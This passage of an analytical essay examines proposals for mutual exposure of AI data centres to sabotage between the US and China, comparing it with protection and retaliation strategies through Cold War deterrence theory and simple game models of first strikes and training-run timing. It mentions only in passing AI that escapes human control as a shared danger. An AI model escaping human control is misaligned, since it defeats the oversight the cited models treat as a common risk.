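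Supporters can add that an agreement might make an attack more politically damaging for the attacker. The signatories could promise to consult before acting, so a government that attacked without consulting would be breaking its word. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training AI as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous, and MAIM's threat of sabotage becomes credible only if those attitudes soften. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to soften, and welcome it. Supporters of MAIM thus hope for a change that would weaken the restraint an exposed site would most depend on.

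Fear of losing its own site might restrain a government, but Mueller doubts that this would be enough for a state that was losing the race. Borrowing a chess comparison from the earlier RAND critique, he says such a state might gladly give up its rook to take the other side's queen. If one country's leading site were much further ahead, equal promises to leave sites exposed would put more at risk for that country. A potential victim could threaten to respond with something worse than a matching attack, but Mueller notes that rivals may not believe a threat that requires escalation.

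Chinese leaders may not want the exchange. Mueller suggests they might prefer to let American companies make the advances first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would damage a source of useful research. This is perhaps the best reason to think exposed sites could remain untouched for years, but it would no longer hold if China came to believe it could no longer catch up.

### Attackers who never signed

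An agreement between Washington and Beijing would restrain only those two governments, but a site that China could disable would also be vulnerable to other countries with long-range missiles or capable cyber forces.

Russia is the obvious example. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because China can compete in AI and Russia cannot. If Russia expected either signatory to dominate it, it would gain little from an agreement that kept the two leaders level with each other. It also has less AI infrastructure to lose, so retaliation in kind would not deter it much. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves give Russia as an example of a weak AI power that might choose outright war.

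Smaller powers can reach some sites too. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Mueller extends the concern to non-state groups and even to AI companies that might attack their commercial rivals. Ordinary security can keep out most of these attackers. Building a site that would resist a Russian attack but remain exposed to a Chinese one is much harder.

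A third party could also set the two signatories against each other. Cold War strategists called it *catalytic war* when a third country provoked a war between two powers. If an American training run failed after an attack from an unknown source, the agreement would cast suspicion on China, the country known to hold plans for disabling that site. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, so false evidence might support the suspicion. Because a missile attack would be much harder to disguise, the danger is greatest with covert sabotage, which is also what supporters of MAIM would prefer governments to use.

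The two governments could reduce this danger by sharing evidence after an unexplained failure, or by inviting Russia to join. Neither step would help much against a country that wanted the agreement to collapse. Russian membership would also add one more government with a recognised interest in disabling the sites.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take as their model, ran into a similar difficulty. When President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would leave it, he said the country had to defend itself against terrorists and "rogue states", none of which had signed the treaty. Signatories to an exposure agreement could come under the same pressure after a single attack by an outsider. But if a government shielded its sites against Russia, its partner would also find them harder to disable and could take the new defences for the start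 of a dash.

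## The case for protection and restraint instead of exposure

A government that fears Russia, or doubts that its treaty partner would hold back in a crisis, could protect its AI sites instead of leaving them open to attack. Several researchers at RAND favour this. They want to make an attack pointless, because the victim's project would survive, or unnecessary, because the attacker would have less to fear.

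In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups a state's options into protecting its AI projects, threatening anyone who attacks them, and making peace look better than attacking. He considers possible attacks on chip factories, power supplies and researchers as well as data centres. He thinks leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI progress matter more than the actual pace.

### Protecting the project

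A state can protect its AI sites by intercepting attacks, hiding the sites or misleading attackers about them, and building them to withstand damage. It can also keep spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries, so that losing one site would not stop the work. None of these measures depends on a rival believing a promise or a threat.

Protection, however, takes time and money before any attack occurs. If extra security and duplicated equipment made a two-year project take a tenth longer, the delay would exceed two months, a large part of a lead that Wildeford and Delaney think is probably only months long. Mueller points out that such delays look worse the more a government values reaching AGI first. The governments with most reason to expect an attack may therefore be the least willing to protect themselves, and private companies may refuse the expense if they doubt the danger. Partial protection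 may achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains weak.

Some of the spending could be worthwhile even if nobody attacked. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries well prepared for recurring AI accidents could end up better off than the country that won the initial race. The paper is about accidents, misuse and disruption rather than missiles, but spare capacity would help after a fire as well as after a strike, though a bunker is much harder to justify on these grounds.

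Mueller calls this strategy "protect and preempt" because a state can also protect itself by destroying its rival's means of attack. He warns that this could trigger a major war. A state that took protection that far would be making the kind of first strike it wanted to prevent.

### Threatening retaliation

The second strategy is cheaper for a state that already has powerful armed forces, as the United States and China do. As Mueller's chess comparison implies, the punishment would have to go beyond a matching attack, and such a threat is hard to make believable. Large missile attacks might risk nuclear war, but a state could attack below some uncertain threshold with little fear of that.

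A government can make its threats more credible by committing itself in public, so that backing down would be embarrassing. It can also place its AI sites near populated areas, which makes an attack more likely to escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building them away from populated areas because they want a limited attack to stay limited. Precise red lines also make threats more credible, although a rival can infer from them how far it can safely go. Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

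Covert attacks are the hardest to deter because the attacking government may expect to escape blame. If it thinks the victim has only a one in four chance of identifying it, a threatened loss of 40 becomes an expected loss of 10.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as American policymakers while China exploited public anger about AI and then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond. The scenario was a demanding test because it mixed protest, propaganda and cyber intrusion, but a real attacker would have good reason to create the same confusion.

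Mueller's partial answer is that attacks small enough to conceal may also do less damage. If so, protection and retaliation complement each other, since a well-protected project could withstand small covert attacks while the threat of retaliation deterred large ones. Exposure would weaken this combination because a covert attack could do more damage to an unprotected site.

### Reassuring the rival

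Governments sometimes start wars they expect to go badly because they think peace would be worse. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, and he suggests that Chinese leaders who foresaw a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. His third strategy is to improve such a government's prospects if it does not attack. The United States could share some technology, develop some AI jointly with Chinese companies, or let outsiders see enough of its projects to calm suspicions.

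Restraint requires a state to give up some of its advantage and to behave consistently for years. Mueller warns that foreign observers notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and trust actions more than words. A state that races hard will struggle to reassure its rival, yet slowing down may earn it little trust. The rival may also doubt promised benefits because the state could withdraw them later, and shared technology could make the rival better at attacking. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they last as long as the other side behaves well.

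The United States and China have made at least one promise of restraint about AI. In November 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) suggests building on this agreement. But neither side probably gave up much by making this promise, so it is little evidence of whether either would keep one that could mean losing the lead in AI.

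Mueller expects states to combine the three strategies, although a state cannot protect itself as fully as possible and also reassure its rival by staying vulnerable. He therefore favours measures that do not undermine one another, such as getting better at identifying attackers. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate how much AGI would add to its power.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

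In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a similar idea to the arrival of AGI. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering the military capabilities that a rival gains from AI. RAND (2026), in a paper on AI policy, uses "resilience" to mean the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Frelinger and Mueller's priority is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

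The resilience part of the strategy gives China less reason to attack American projects. The countermeasures give the United States less reason to attack Chinese ones, because a government that can cope with its rival's new weapons has less need to prevent them. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast interview, Mueller traced several dangers to the belief that one state will inevitably dominate the world after crossing an AGI threshold, and Frelinger spoke of "self-induced fears". Supporters of exposure consider that fear reasonable and try to give governments a way to act on it.

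The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the strategy, gives further details second-hand, listing hardening, dispersal, protection for staff, a new agency to speed up responses and an intelligence centre to watch rivals' AI. The reviewer doubts that all this would be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller claim. The reviewer also sees a contradiction, because they criticise MAIM for assuming that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet expect the intelligence centre to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. This objection has some force, but a mistake under their strategy would waste money on an unnecessary countermeasure, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary strike that could start a war.

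The reviewer's stronger objection is that AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to develop countermeasures. Riding out the transition might then "merely postpone strategic irrelevance". Hendrycks and Khoja want to be able to sabotage a rival because of the same concern about rapid self-improvement.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", which also depends on resilience but adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would learn as much as possible about the other's progress and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Each would also protect its AI industry, and American society in particular would prepare for other dangers from AI, such as terrorist attacks. Mazarr thinks these dangers will accumulate gradually and that disabling a rival's data centres would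 not remove them.

He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to suffice. In a game model by Philip Root, published by RAND, both countries choose sabotage when they choose only once, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding repeated encounters made the competition worse. Cooperation became possible only when Root added shared dangers, such as AI that escapes human control or spreads to others.

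Resilience could make the promise Mazarr proposes easier to keep, because a government gives up little by promising not to attack a project it could not stop anyway. So it matters that he makes resilience the centrepiece of the strategy and treats the promise as a starting point. He also wants each side to be sure it can retaliate.

However, parts of the proposal conflict. Mazarr wants good intelligence about rival projects but also recommends hiding parts of a country's own AI infrastructure. If both governments followed this advice, each would know less about the other. Hardening and dispersal would interfere less with intelligence, since a government can let its rival see a well-protected site.

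### When a rival takes protection for a dash

A state that makes itself safer can make its rival feel less safe, even if neither intends harm. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*. Hendrycks and Khoja reject secretive hardening because they think rivals would take it as proof of a bid for dominance. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises a similar concern about Rideout, namely that Beijing might read American hardening as "breakout preparation".

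A protective measure looks less alarming the more often peaceful states would take it too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival intends a dash, and that 90 per cent of states intending one would take each of the measures below. All the figures are invented.

| Measure the rival takes | Share of peaceful states that would take it | Chance that the rival intends a dash, given the measure |
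|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security against thieves and terrorists | 90% | 10% |
| Several hardened sites instead of one | 30% | 25% |
| A deep bunker | 5% | 67% |

The government learns nothing new from ordinary security, but a bunker is strong evidence of a dash. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf gave peaceful states a better reason to harden their own, which should make moderate hardening less suspicious. An exposure agreement would make it more suspicious. If only 5 per cent of peaceful states would break a promise not to harden, several hardened sites would become as alarming as a bunker. This would make a real dash easier to recognise, but a state that hardened its sites against Russia would look just as suspicious as one making a dash.

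Even a rival that believed in the builder's good intentions would worry about protection, because those intentions might change after the site was finished. Mueller notes that most measures to protect AI projects, unlike a larger army, add little offensive military power. That is reassuring if AI brings gradual gains that rivals can match or counter, but much less so if a protected project could produce a decisive weapon. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr therefore answer the security dilemma well only if the rival has time to catch up.

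### Exposed compute and protected retaliation

Two AI rivals could leave their largest data centres exposed, as nuclear powers have done with their cities, while protecting the missiles, cyber units and command networks they would use to retaliate. Mazarr similarly calls for guaranteed retaliation, but he would protect the compute as well.

The compromise would only partly satisfy each camp. Supporters of exposure would keep the ability to disable a dash, and neither side would build a bunker. Supporters of protection would know that an attacker could not escape punishment by destroying the victim's forces. But fear of retaliation would weaken the threat of sabotage, as it would with the deterrence that Baum and colleagues suggested.

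The earlier example of a government that would lose 100 if its rival's dash succeeded shows the conflict. In its final version, a strike on an exposed site worked nine times in ten and the attacker lost 9 by striking, so the government would strike if it thought the dash had more than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. If it also expected to lose 36 through retaliation, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. If it expected to lose 81 or more through retaliation, it would never strike, and exposure would no longer discourage a dash. An expected loss between 36 and 81 might suit both camps, since it would prevent strikes on weak suspicion but allow them on strong evidence. But governments could hardly set the punishment so precisely, and a covert attacker might expect to avoid it altogether.

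The protected forces would also have to withstand whatever the exposed site produced. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that nuclear forces only buy time for a state without a comparable AI base. If so, the compromise would be least stable when AI began to threaten those forces, because a government would want to strike while it could still retaliate effectively. If Fearon is right that well-prepared nuclear forces would survive the arrival of AGI, the compromise would be safer, but governments would also have much less reason to disable a rival's project.

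Exposure discourages a dash only if an attack is possible, so Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack would remain a problem in either case. An agreement could allow attacks in response to a dash, but it would then have to specify how a government could recognise one.

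## Who gains by striking first

Nuclear strategists concluded that exposed cities discourage a first strike, while exposed weapons encourage one. Supporters and critics of agreed exposure disagree about whether an exposed data centre is more like a city or a bomber on an open runway.

### Hostage or target

Schelling argues in chapter 10 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960) that the incentive to strike first depends on what a weapon can hit. A weapon that can kill people but cannot hit the enemy's missiles and bombers gives its owner no reason to fire first, since the enemy could reply just as well afterwards. A weapon that can destroy missiles and bombers does give its owner a reason, since using it early would weaken the reply. Schelling compares such weapons to the revolver of the Old West, which let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would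 die.

On this view, the number that matters is how many weapons would survive an attack. Schelling thought that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that one outdated atomic bomb might destroy many modern jets and missiles. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) wrote that a standoff between two forces that can both retaliate is like "an exchange of hostages".

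By this test, compute looks mostly like a hostage, since a state that lost its largest data centre would still have its missiles and cyber units. The university course notes *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* define each side's penalty for waiting as the damage it could do by striking first minus the damage it could do after absorbing an attack. The two penalties multiplied together measure how unstable the balance is. If each side could do 100 units of damage by striking first and 95 after losing its largest data centre, the result is 5 × 5, or 25. If each could do only 40 after the loss, the result is 60 × 60, or 3,600.

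The penalty would be that large only if the retaliating forces needed the lost compute. They might, if a cyber unit used AI systems at the exposed site to find weaknesses in foreign networks. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a government could keep a copy of the weights and a modest stock of chips at a protected military base. An agreement that covered only the largest sites would allow this. If a government neglected to do it, a first strike on its data centre could weaken its ability to retaliate, as a strike on Wohlstetter's bombers would have.

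However, compute also differs from a city in the way Mazarr's example of Moscow showed, because an attacker may gain directly by destroying it.

| What the owner leaves exposed | Would its loss weaken the owner's reply? | Would its loss help the attacker directly? |
|---|---|---|
| A city | Hardly | No |
| Bombers on an open airfield | Yes | Yes, because the attacker has fewer bombers to fear |
| A large AI data centre | Only if the forces that reply depend on it | Yes, if the attacker fears the owner's AI project |

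Schelling's rule is therefore reassuring about preemption, provided that the victim can reliably hit back, but it says little about prevention.

### What a first strike is worth

A small model with invented payoffs illustrates how these two motives combine. Two states each have one large AI site. If neither strikes, each gets 0. If both lose their sites, each gets −20. If one state disables its rival's site and keeps its own, it gets 50 and the rival gets −100.

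Let *q* be the probability that the victim of an attack disables the attacker's site in return, and let *c* be all other harm the attacker suffers as a result, such as lost trade, angry allies and military retaliation. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will strike if it waits. Striking is worth −20*q* + 50(1 − *q*) − *c* on average. Waiting is worth *p*(−20*q* − 100(1 − *q*)), because the state loses nothing unless the rival strikes, and it then has the same chance *q* of hitting back successfully. Striking is better for the state if the first amount is larger.

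Suppose attacking carries a penalty of 30 and the victim has an even chance of hitting back. Striking is then worth −10 + 25 − 30, or −15. Waiting is worth −60*p*, where *p* is the probability that the rival strikes, so the state does better by striking if *p* is greater than one quarter.

| Other costs of attacking (*c*) | Chance that the victim disables the attacker's site (*q*) | Value of striking | Value of waiting if the rival is certain to strike | When the state should strike |
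|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | −43 | −28 | Never |
| 30 | 0.5 | −15 | −60 | If *p* is above 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.9 | −23 | −28 | If *p* is above 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.5 | +5 | −60 | Always |

When the attack costs 10 and the victim has an even chance of hitting back, the state should strike preventively, even if it is sure that the rival means no harm. When the attack costs 30 and the victim's chance of hitting back is the same, a state that felt safe would hold back, but it would attack if it thought there was a one in four chance that the rival meant harm. Schelling's householder and burglar illustrate this second case.

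The first-strike advantage is the value of striking minus the value of waiting when the rival is certain to strike. The −20*q* in both values cancels, leaving 150(1 − *q*) − *c*. Preemption is never worthwhile if this is negative, which requires *q* to be greater than 1 − *c*/150. If the attack's cost *c* is 30, the victim needs more than an 80 per cent chance of hitting back. If *c* is 10, it needs more than about 93 per cent, and if *c* is zero, its retaliation would have to be certain to succeed.

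This helps to explain why critics and supporters read the same proposal so differently. Critics emphasise that agreed exposure makes attacks easier, while supporters emphasise that it also exposes the attacker's own site to retaliation. In the model, the agreement lowers *c* and raises *q*. If it took a pair of states from *c* = 30 and *q* = 0.5 to *c* = 10 and *q* = 0.9, the suspicion needed to justify a strike would rise from 25 to 82 per cent, making both states much safer. If *q* rose only to 0.6, a suspicion of about 4 per cent would be enough, making them much less safe. With *c* at 10, the agreement improves safety only if *q* rises above about 0.72.

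Physical exposure alone would not raise *q* to that level, since *q* also depends on the victim's willingness to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that governments will learn to tolerate some sabotage. In the model, a victim that tolerates sabotage half the time cannot have a *q* above 0.5, so a rival whose attack costs only 10 should always strike. The more sabotage a state tolerates, the more tempting it is to attack that state when it is not making a dash. An attacker that expected to escape blame would be in a similar position.

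The resources an attack requires also depend on how many sites the attacker has to disable. Schelling gave an example in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and the attacker wants to leave the defender with fewer than 100 missiles. The attacker needs to fire just over 200 missiles if the defender has 200, more than 800 if the defender has 400, and more than 2,400 if the defender has 800.

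The same arithmetic applies to data centres. If each attempt on a site has an even chance of working, an attacker that wants to leave only one site running on average needs 2 attempts against two sites, 8 against four and 24 against eight. A country could therefore make its data centres hard to disable by building more of them, even if every site stayed above ground and in plain view. An agreement that limited hardening and hiding but not dispersal might gradually stop deterring a dash, but dispersal would also make a surprise attack less tempting.

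### A state that would welcome losing both sites

Retaliation deters a government only if it minds the damage. The model assigns a state a payoff of −20 when both sides lose their sites, but a state that is well behind might prefer that outcome to the status quo because it would wipe out the rival's lead. Mueller compared this trade to giving up a rook to take a queen.

Suppose such a state gets +20 when both sites are gone, and all the other payoffs stay the same. If attacking carries a penalty of 10 and the victim has a 90 per cent chance of hitting back, striking is worth 18 + 5 − 10, or 13. Waiting is worth at most 8, even if the rival is certain to strike, so the state should always attack. Certain retaliation in kind would not deter it, since striking a rival that meant no harm would still be worth 20 − 10, or 10. If the penalty is 30, however, the state should never strike when *q*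 is 0.9.

Near-certain retaliation therefore makes it tolerable for attacks to be easy only when the rivals are roughly level. Losses and risks other than retaliation deter a rival that is behind, and agreed exposure reduces them. An exposure agreement between two close competitors could become dangerous if one pulled ahead, even if both kept every promise.

A government's fear of defeat matters too. Its leaders might put the loss from being the only one disabled at −300 instead of −100, perhaps because they thought the winner would dominate them permanently. If an attack cost 30 and the victim had a 90 per cent chance of hitting back, the state should then strike if *p* were above about 0.90, whereas with the original payoffs it should never strike. With an even chance of retaliation, the threshold would fall from 0.25 to about 0.09.

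### Whether suspicion feeds on itself

So far each government's *p* has been taken as given, but in a crisis each government's estimate depends on the other's. Schelling tested in chapter 9 whether this makes fear grow with each round of guessing, as the story of the householder suggests it could, and found that it does not for two calm and well-informed players.

In his game, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each player also has a known probability of attacking when he ought not to, through error, irrationality or a misjudged payoff. If that probability is 0.2 for both, neither gains by attacking. If it is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, the safer player should attack in self-defence, and the riskier one, who can foresee this, attacks as well. With these payoffs, fear adds nothing to the risk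 of error while both probabilities are below 0.5, but war is certain if either is above it.

Schelling's general formula compares the loss from mistakenly attacking with the loss from mistakenly holding back. A player should hold back as long as *p*/(1 − *p*) is less than the first loss divided by the second, which gives the thresholds in the table above. When the loss from an attack is 30 and *q* is 0.5, the player loses 15 by attacking a harmless rival and 45 by failing to forestall a real attack. The ratio is one third, so the player should hold back as long as *p* is below one quarter.

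For AI sites, this suggests that relations could worsen gradually for a long time without consequence, until one more small decline had a very large effect. If two governments each put the risk of an unprovoked attack at 20 per cent, both would hold back. If one raised its estimate to 30 per cent, it would strike, and the other would have reason to strike first, even if it had not been worried until then.

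Real governments are less steady than Schelling's players. He showed that fear does multiply if people shoot from nervousness, because each man's fright makes him more likely to fire, which frightens the other. A committee can behave the same way even if its members stay calm. If they disagree about how much danger justifies an attack, and chance affects who attends the vote, a rise in the estimated danger makes a majority for attack somewhat more likely. The other side sees this and has more reason to worry. Cabinets and security councils resemble this committee much more than a single calm player, so the thresholds in the table are probably too optimistic.

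Schelling also concluded that a player can do better by losing the ability to attack by surprise. In his example, one player has a 60 per cent chance of attacking without good reason and the other, more reliable player has a 20 per cent chance. The reliable player should attack first, and since both see this, both attack and get 0. If the reliable player could not achieve surprise, he would no longer gain by attacking. Both would then hold back, and his expected payoff would rise from 0 to 0.08.

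Under an exposure agreement, each government would want its rival to have a secure means of retaliating, including the protected chips its cyber units need, because a rival that is sure it can retaliate later has less reason to attack first. Schelling compared this to two suspicious partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. The United States might therefore benefit from telling China about a weakness in Chinese retaliatory forces, though it is hard to imagine an American official proposing this.

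### Why a first-strike advantage does not always lead to war

In the model, two states that can attack at a cost of 10 and retaliate 90 per cent of the time have a first-strike advantage of 5, so each would rather strike than be struck. But neither should attack unless it thinks the other is more than 82 per cent likely to attack, and if both governments know this, neither has much reason to think so.

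The political scientist Robert Powell made a more general version of this point in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), which studied games that remain completely stable even though each side would do better by striking first than by striking second. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors that interact to produce stability. His result counts against the claim that exposure must be dangerous because it makes a first strike easier. A government in a crisis also has choices that the small model leaves out, such as making a concession, and it may prefer these to war even when striking first looks better than waiting to be hit.

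The states in Powell's model, though, faced terrible retaliation whoever struck first, so each had a strong reason to look for another way out of the crisis. A government that could disable a data centre without killing anyone, and expected little retaliation, would have less reason to look for one.

Instability can also make governments more careful. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models each side's incentive to strike first as depending on the other's ability to strike back and on what each expects the other to do. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. By analogy, the United States and China might take more care to avoid an ordinary military clash if it could easily lead to strikes on AI sites. But the effect should be much weaker for data centres, because few governments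 would fear losing one as much as they fear nuclear war.

### How seldom wars begin by preemption

History gives some support to those who doubt that fear alone starts wars. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995) examines wars between states since 1816 and classes only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter thought the political damage a state suffers by attacking first was an important reason there were so few.

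If most crises between armed rivals pass without a preemptive attack, a government with an exposed AI site has some reason to expect its own crisis to pass the same way. But that history mostly concerns attacks that brought heavy losses. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, uses bargaining to explain why preemption is rare. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there is normally a range of settlements that both would prefer to fighting. A first-strike advantage narrows that range, and war follows if the advantage is greater than the losses from fighting, which seldom happens. An agreement that greatly reduced the losses from attacking would change the condition that, on this explanation, made preemption rare.

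Preventive wars, which a state starts because it fears its rival's future strength, are much more common than preemptive ones. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 19 to 33 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars were preemptive or preventive, depending on how they are classified. Its best estimate is 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. If Reiter was right that only three were preemptive, most of the rest must have been preventive, although the two counts use different definitions. The combined share rose from 15–18 per cent in 1815–1900 to 30–39 per cent after 1945.

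These figures suggest that critics of exposure should worry less about two governments each tempted to attack for fear that the other will attack first, and more about one government that calmly decides to stop a rival while it can. The figures leave out crises in which a government considered attacking and decided against it, so they cannot show how often fear of a rival leads to war. They also leave out sabotage that did not lead to war, which is the outcome supporters of exposure expect.

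### Race models with and without an attack

RAND has published two game models of the AI race, and only Philip Root's lets a country attack. In his model, sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. This resembles the case in the table where a state should always strike, regardless of mutual suspicion. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might produce, which make the situation less stable, as preemptive strikes do. He starts from a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. This assumes that a country gains more from sabotage than it loses, which is the point in dispute.

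The other model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has no attack option. Each of two countries chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and the first to do so gets *A* while the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone is first with probability 1 − *x*, where *x* is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *d*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

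A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *d*. If the gain exceeds *d*, both countries race and end up worse off. If *d* is larger, both can hold back, provided each trusts the other to do so. For example, if being first is worth 100 more than being second and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 30. The countries would race if *d* were 10 but could both hold back if *d* were 40.

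This model includes war only as part of a loss that falls on both countries equally, so a country that races never has to fear an attack aimed at its own project. Agreed exposure is meant to create that fear, so the model's finding that large prizes keep countries racing is not evidence against such agreements. The model also cannot show whether a crisis would end in a strike.

The example leaves out sabotage. Suppose that when one country accelerates alone, its rival's sabotage stops it from being first with probability *s*. Its chance of being first then falls from 0.8 to 0.8(1 − *s*). If *s* is one quarter, that chance is 0.6, only slightly better than the even chance it would have by holding back, and its gain falls from 30 to 10. If *d* is 10, it gains nothing by racing, so any more reliable sabotage would deter it.

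Suppose the rival attacks whether or not the country races, because it is frightened or because attacking is easy. The country then has a 0.375 chance of being first if it holds back and a 0.6 chance if it races. The gain from racing rises to 22.5, which is more than the 10 it loses by racing, so the country should race. Sabotage works as often as before, but it no longer deters the country from racing, because holding back no longer protects it from attack.

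## Pressure to strike before a training run finishes

The payoffs in those models stay the same from one day to the next. In a real capability dash they would change, because the project would be easiest to stop during the training run and much harder to stop soon afterwards. A government considering a strike could safely wait for better evidence early in the run but not near its end, when the exposed site would be an easy target and little time would be left to hit it.

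### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) tries to explain why rational governments sometimes fail to reach a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Part of the explanation is the *commitment problem*. No higher authority enforces bargains between states, so a state may refuse a bargain it likes because it expects the other side to break it later.

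Suppose a state is about to become much stronger. It can offer its rival generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to offer them next year, when it could force the rival to accept worse ones. The rival may therefore attack now, even if both sides agree about how strong each of them is and neither wants a war. Fearon's declining state attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept", rather than because it fears that the other will attack it later.

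Fearon's example is 1914. German leaders expected Russia's army to keep growing, and a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans without ever invading Germany or Austria. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but nobody would have expected it to keep that promise once Austria could no longer resist. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

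Even if the United States sincerely promised China that it would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, China would still have to consider what later American presidents might demand once nobody could refuse them. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that this commitment problem adds significantly to the risk of war.

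Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculated how large a coming shift in power must be for the declining state to do better by fighting now. Let *p* be the rising state's chance of winning a war today, Δ how much that chance is about to rise, and *d* the share of the disputed prize that a war would destroy. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of the prize. If it waits, the rising state will insist on at least what it could then win by fighting, (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*), and the declining state gets at most the rest. When both states care enough about the future, the declining state does better by fighting if Δ is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*).

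Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to go from 50 to 80 per cent, and a war would destroy a tenth of the prize. The declining state can expect 45 per cent of the prize by fighting now and at most 28 per cent by waiting, so it fights. At that level of destruction, any rise of more than about 11 percentage points is enough to make it fight. If a war would destroy a quarter of the prize, the rise has to exceed 33 points, and if it would destroy half, no rise is large enough.

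Exposure directly affects *d*. If an agreement let a state disable its rival's project with little destruction on either side, a much smaller expected shift in power would justify an attack. The nuclear powers were in the opposite situation, because a war between them would have destroyed nearly everything they could have fought over.

Fearon notes that the rising state could solve the commitment problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make matching gains. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to give the rival a copy of the model weights. The state could not take these back, whereas it could break a promise to share the benefits of its AI. It would have to hand over copies during the training run, because the rival could not rely on a promise to do so at the end. It is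 hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing agreeing to this.

Agreed exposure is a weaker version of the same remedy. A state that leaves its chips within its rival's reach after the run has finished limits its new strength, as long as that strength depends on the chips. Whether exposure has this effect depends on what a strike could still achieve at each stage.

### What a strike delays

Suppose a rival disables a site on day *t* of a training run, and the owner needs *R* days to regain equivalent compute. The finished model arrives *R* days late if an up-to-date copy of the partly trained model survives at another site, and *R* + *t* days late if no copy survives, because the owner must repeat the training already done.

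The table uses a 120-day run and a 365-day rebuild time. Both figures are invented, and the real rebuild time could be very different. The last column covers a case the formula leaves out, in which the owner finishes the run at a second site a quarter as powerful, so each remaining day of work takes four days.

| When the rival strikes | Delay if no copy survives elsewhere | Delay if a copy survives but the owner has to rebuild | Delay if a copy survives and a smaller site takes over |
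|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 425 days | 365 days | 180 days |
| Day 119 | 484 days | 365 days | 3 days |
| After the owner has copied the finished weights elsewhere | None | None | None |

Once the finished weights are stored at another site, a strike can no longer delay the model's creation and can only stop the owner from using the model on a large scale.

The delay a strike causes depends more on whether the developer has a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere than on the day of the strike. Without a copy, an attacker that waits from day 60 to day 119 adds 59 days to the delay, an increase of about 14 per cent. With a copy but no second site where training can resume, waiting adds nothing. If the developer has both, the attacker does best to strike early, because a strike on day 119 would delay the developer by only three days. A developer that sent a copy to another site every ten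 days would never lose more than ten days of training.

An exposure agreement that covered only buildings would do little to make a project vulnerable if its owner kept copies of the partly trained model elsewhere and had a second site ready. The two governments could also promise to keep partly trained models only at the exposed site, but neither could check that the other had not copied a file. A promise about the size of second sites would be easier to check.

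### The last weeks of a run

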